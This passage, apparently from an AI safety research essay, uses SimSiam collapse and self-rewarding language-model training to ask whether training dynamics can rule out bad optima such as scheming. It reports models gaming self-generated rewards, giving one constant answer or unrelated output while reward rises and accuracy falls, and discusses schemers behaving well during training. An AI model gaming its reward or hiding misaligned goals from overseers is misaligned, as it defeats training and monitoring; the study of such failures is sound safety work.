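Turner, and Belrose and Pope, can cite BYOL and SimSiam as a clear example of a bad optimum that training usually avoids. The two methods also show why counting solutions is a poor way to predict which one training will reach. In Ponce and colleagues' linear model with single-number inputs, collapse is a single point and the stable useful solutions form a sphere. Judging by the count, the probability of collapse should be near zero, yet a substantial share of the simulated runs collapsed. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how likely training is to start in each solution's basin of attraction.

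The other side has support too. We can't tell from SimSiam's loss that a ResNet-18 will do much worse on ImageNet than a ResNet-50. Researchers learned this by trying it, which was practical because a failed run wastes little more than computing time.

The analogy with scheming is weak for three reasons. SimSiam avoids its optimum partly because its updates don't follow the gradient of its loss, whereas policy-gradient updates do, on average, raise the expected reward. Collapse is also easy to detect on the training images, while a schemer by definition behaves well in training. Finally, an encoder that only embeds images has no evident use for long-term plans, so we can infer little from its failure to collapse about the goals of a system that can make such plans.

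### Language models that reward their own majority answer

In some forms of language-model training, the model does move toward the degenerate optimum. Researchers usually train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Without an answer key, they can sample several of the model's answers to each problem and reward those that match the most common one. As in SimSiam, the target comes from the model's own current outputs, and the update treats it as fixed. A model that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, but Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that a model can also earn it by giving the same answer to every problem.

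Early results are often good. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, it at first improved about as fast as it did with correct labels. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By then the model was producing nearly random text followed by an answer that hardly depended on the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which the model answered "0", which made its answers agree.

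Tuning delays the failure but rarely prevents it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) varied the main training settings and found that nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports improvement from majority voting only in models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

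Evidence from the start of training looks much more reassuring. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates based on majority answers with updates based on correct ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two directions was 1 within error on all five models tested. Wrong answers did little harm because their effects on the weights pointed in different directions and largely canceled. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards also left the direction intact, but reversing the same share according to response length reduced the cosine to 0.287.

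These results are consistent with the later collapse. The main comparison covered only 20 steps, and training with correct labels still ended ahead. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk over nine consecutive steps, so the errors already shared a small component.

Such a shared component can take over training, according to Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The probability of the first answer to problem $i$ is $p_i = \sigma(u_i + \lambda v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all problems and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. With three sampled answers per problem, the average push toward the first answer is

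$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This push strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. Each $u_i$ receives a signal from only one problem, while $v$ receives signals from all of them. While most answers are uncertain, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, a small random shift in $v$ grows. If there are many problems, each answer takes longer to become certain, so the shift in $v$ has more time to grow.

Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them. With the constant fitted to the simulations, it is

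$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $F_{\max} \approx 0.096$ is the strongest possible push and $F_0$ is the push at the start. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, this gives about 500 problems, close to the 536 found in simulation. An initial confidence of 73% raises the number to about 4,500. This could explain why He and colleagues saw stable training with 32 or 128 problems but collapse with 512 or more.

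Ding's model is also a counterexample to counting solutions, in the opposite direction from the addition problem. Because $F$ is the derivative of $-p(1-p)$ with respect to $u_i + \lambda v$, the average update follows the gradient of an ordinary loss, the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$. All $2^N$ patterns of fully confident answers minimize that loss, but only two of them give the same answer to every problem. Increasing the number of problems makes those two a smaller share of the solutions, yet it makes training more likely to end at one of them.

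### What assurance from training dynamics requires

An argument that relies on training dynamics to rule out a bad outcome should state which training recipes the evidence covers. For example, experiments support the claim that SimSiam avoids collapse with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at its default settings, but not the general claim that it avoids collapse. Similarly, He and colleagues' finding that small problem sets are stable comes from one model trained for 600 steps.

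We also need to measure the margin by which a run avoids failure, because a successful run may have come close to failing. In the worked linear example, the margin is the distance between the starting $p$ and the boundary at 0.117. For a real network, researchers have to push training toward failure and see how far they can go before it fails, as Arbel and colleagues did by shrinking a ResNet-18's initial weights.

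He and colleagues propose a comparable measure for majority voting. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with correct labels. The measure requires an answer key because its definition compares the rewards with the true ones, although He and colleagues say that it needs no labels.

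Measurements taken only before training are less reliable. Ding tried to predict collapse in small transformers from how strongly their initial weights linked different problems. The best predictor was right in 71% of cases, and nearly all its errors were failures to predict a collapse. In one setting, almost no problems were in the unstable range when measured before training, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The predictions failed partly because training changed the links.

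Monitoring therefore has to continue during training, using a measure that training doesn't optimize. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged its own answers, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts stabilized training. Stopping early also avoided the collapse, but the model's judgments could still be exploited. For encoders, the equivalent checks are the spread and spectrum of the embeddings, along with a few labeled tests.

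Any change in scale, optimizer or training length calls for new tests. A 300-step trial of majority voting on DAPO would have ended before accuracy peaked, and a short run would have missed the decay of DINOv3's patch embeddings. Adding data can also be risky, as it was for SimSiam with small networks and for majority voting. In Ding's simulations, switching the optimizer to Adam changed the critical number of problems, but not how that number depended on the strength of sharing.

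A loss with a good optimum helps only if training gets close to that optimum and the loss measures the right thing. For instance, an anti-collapse term on the projector did not reliably prevent collapse in LeWorldModel's encoder. Ding added a reward for balancing the two answers across problems, which stopped the transformer from giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

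In practice, an anti-collapse penalty can also be used to test the finished network. If the penalty on the encoder's own output is close to zero on a large set of new images, the encoder has not collapsed on those images, regardless of how training proceeded. SimSiam's loss can't be used this way, because both collapsed and non-collapsed networks can minimize it.
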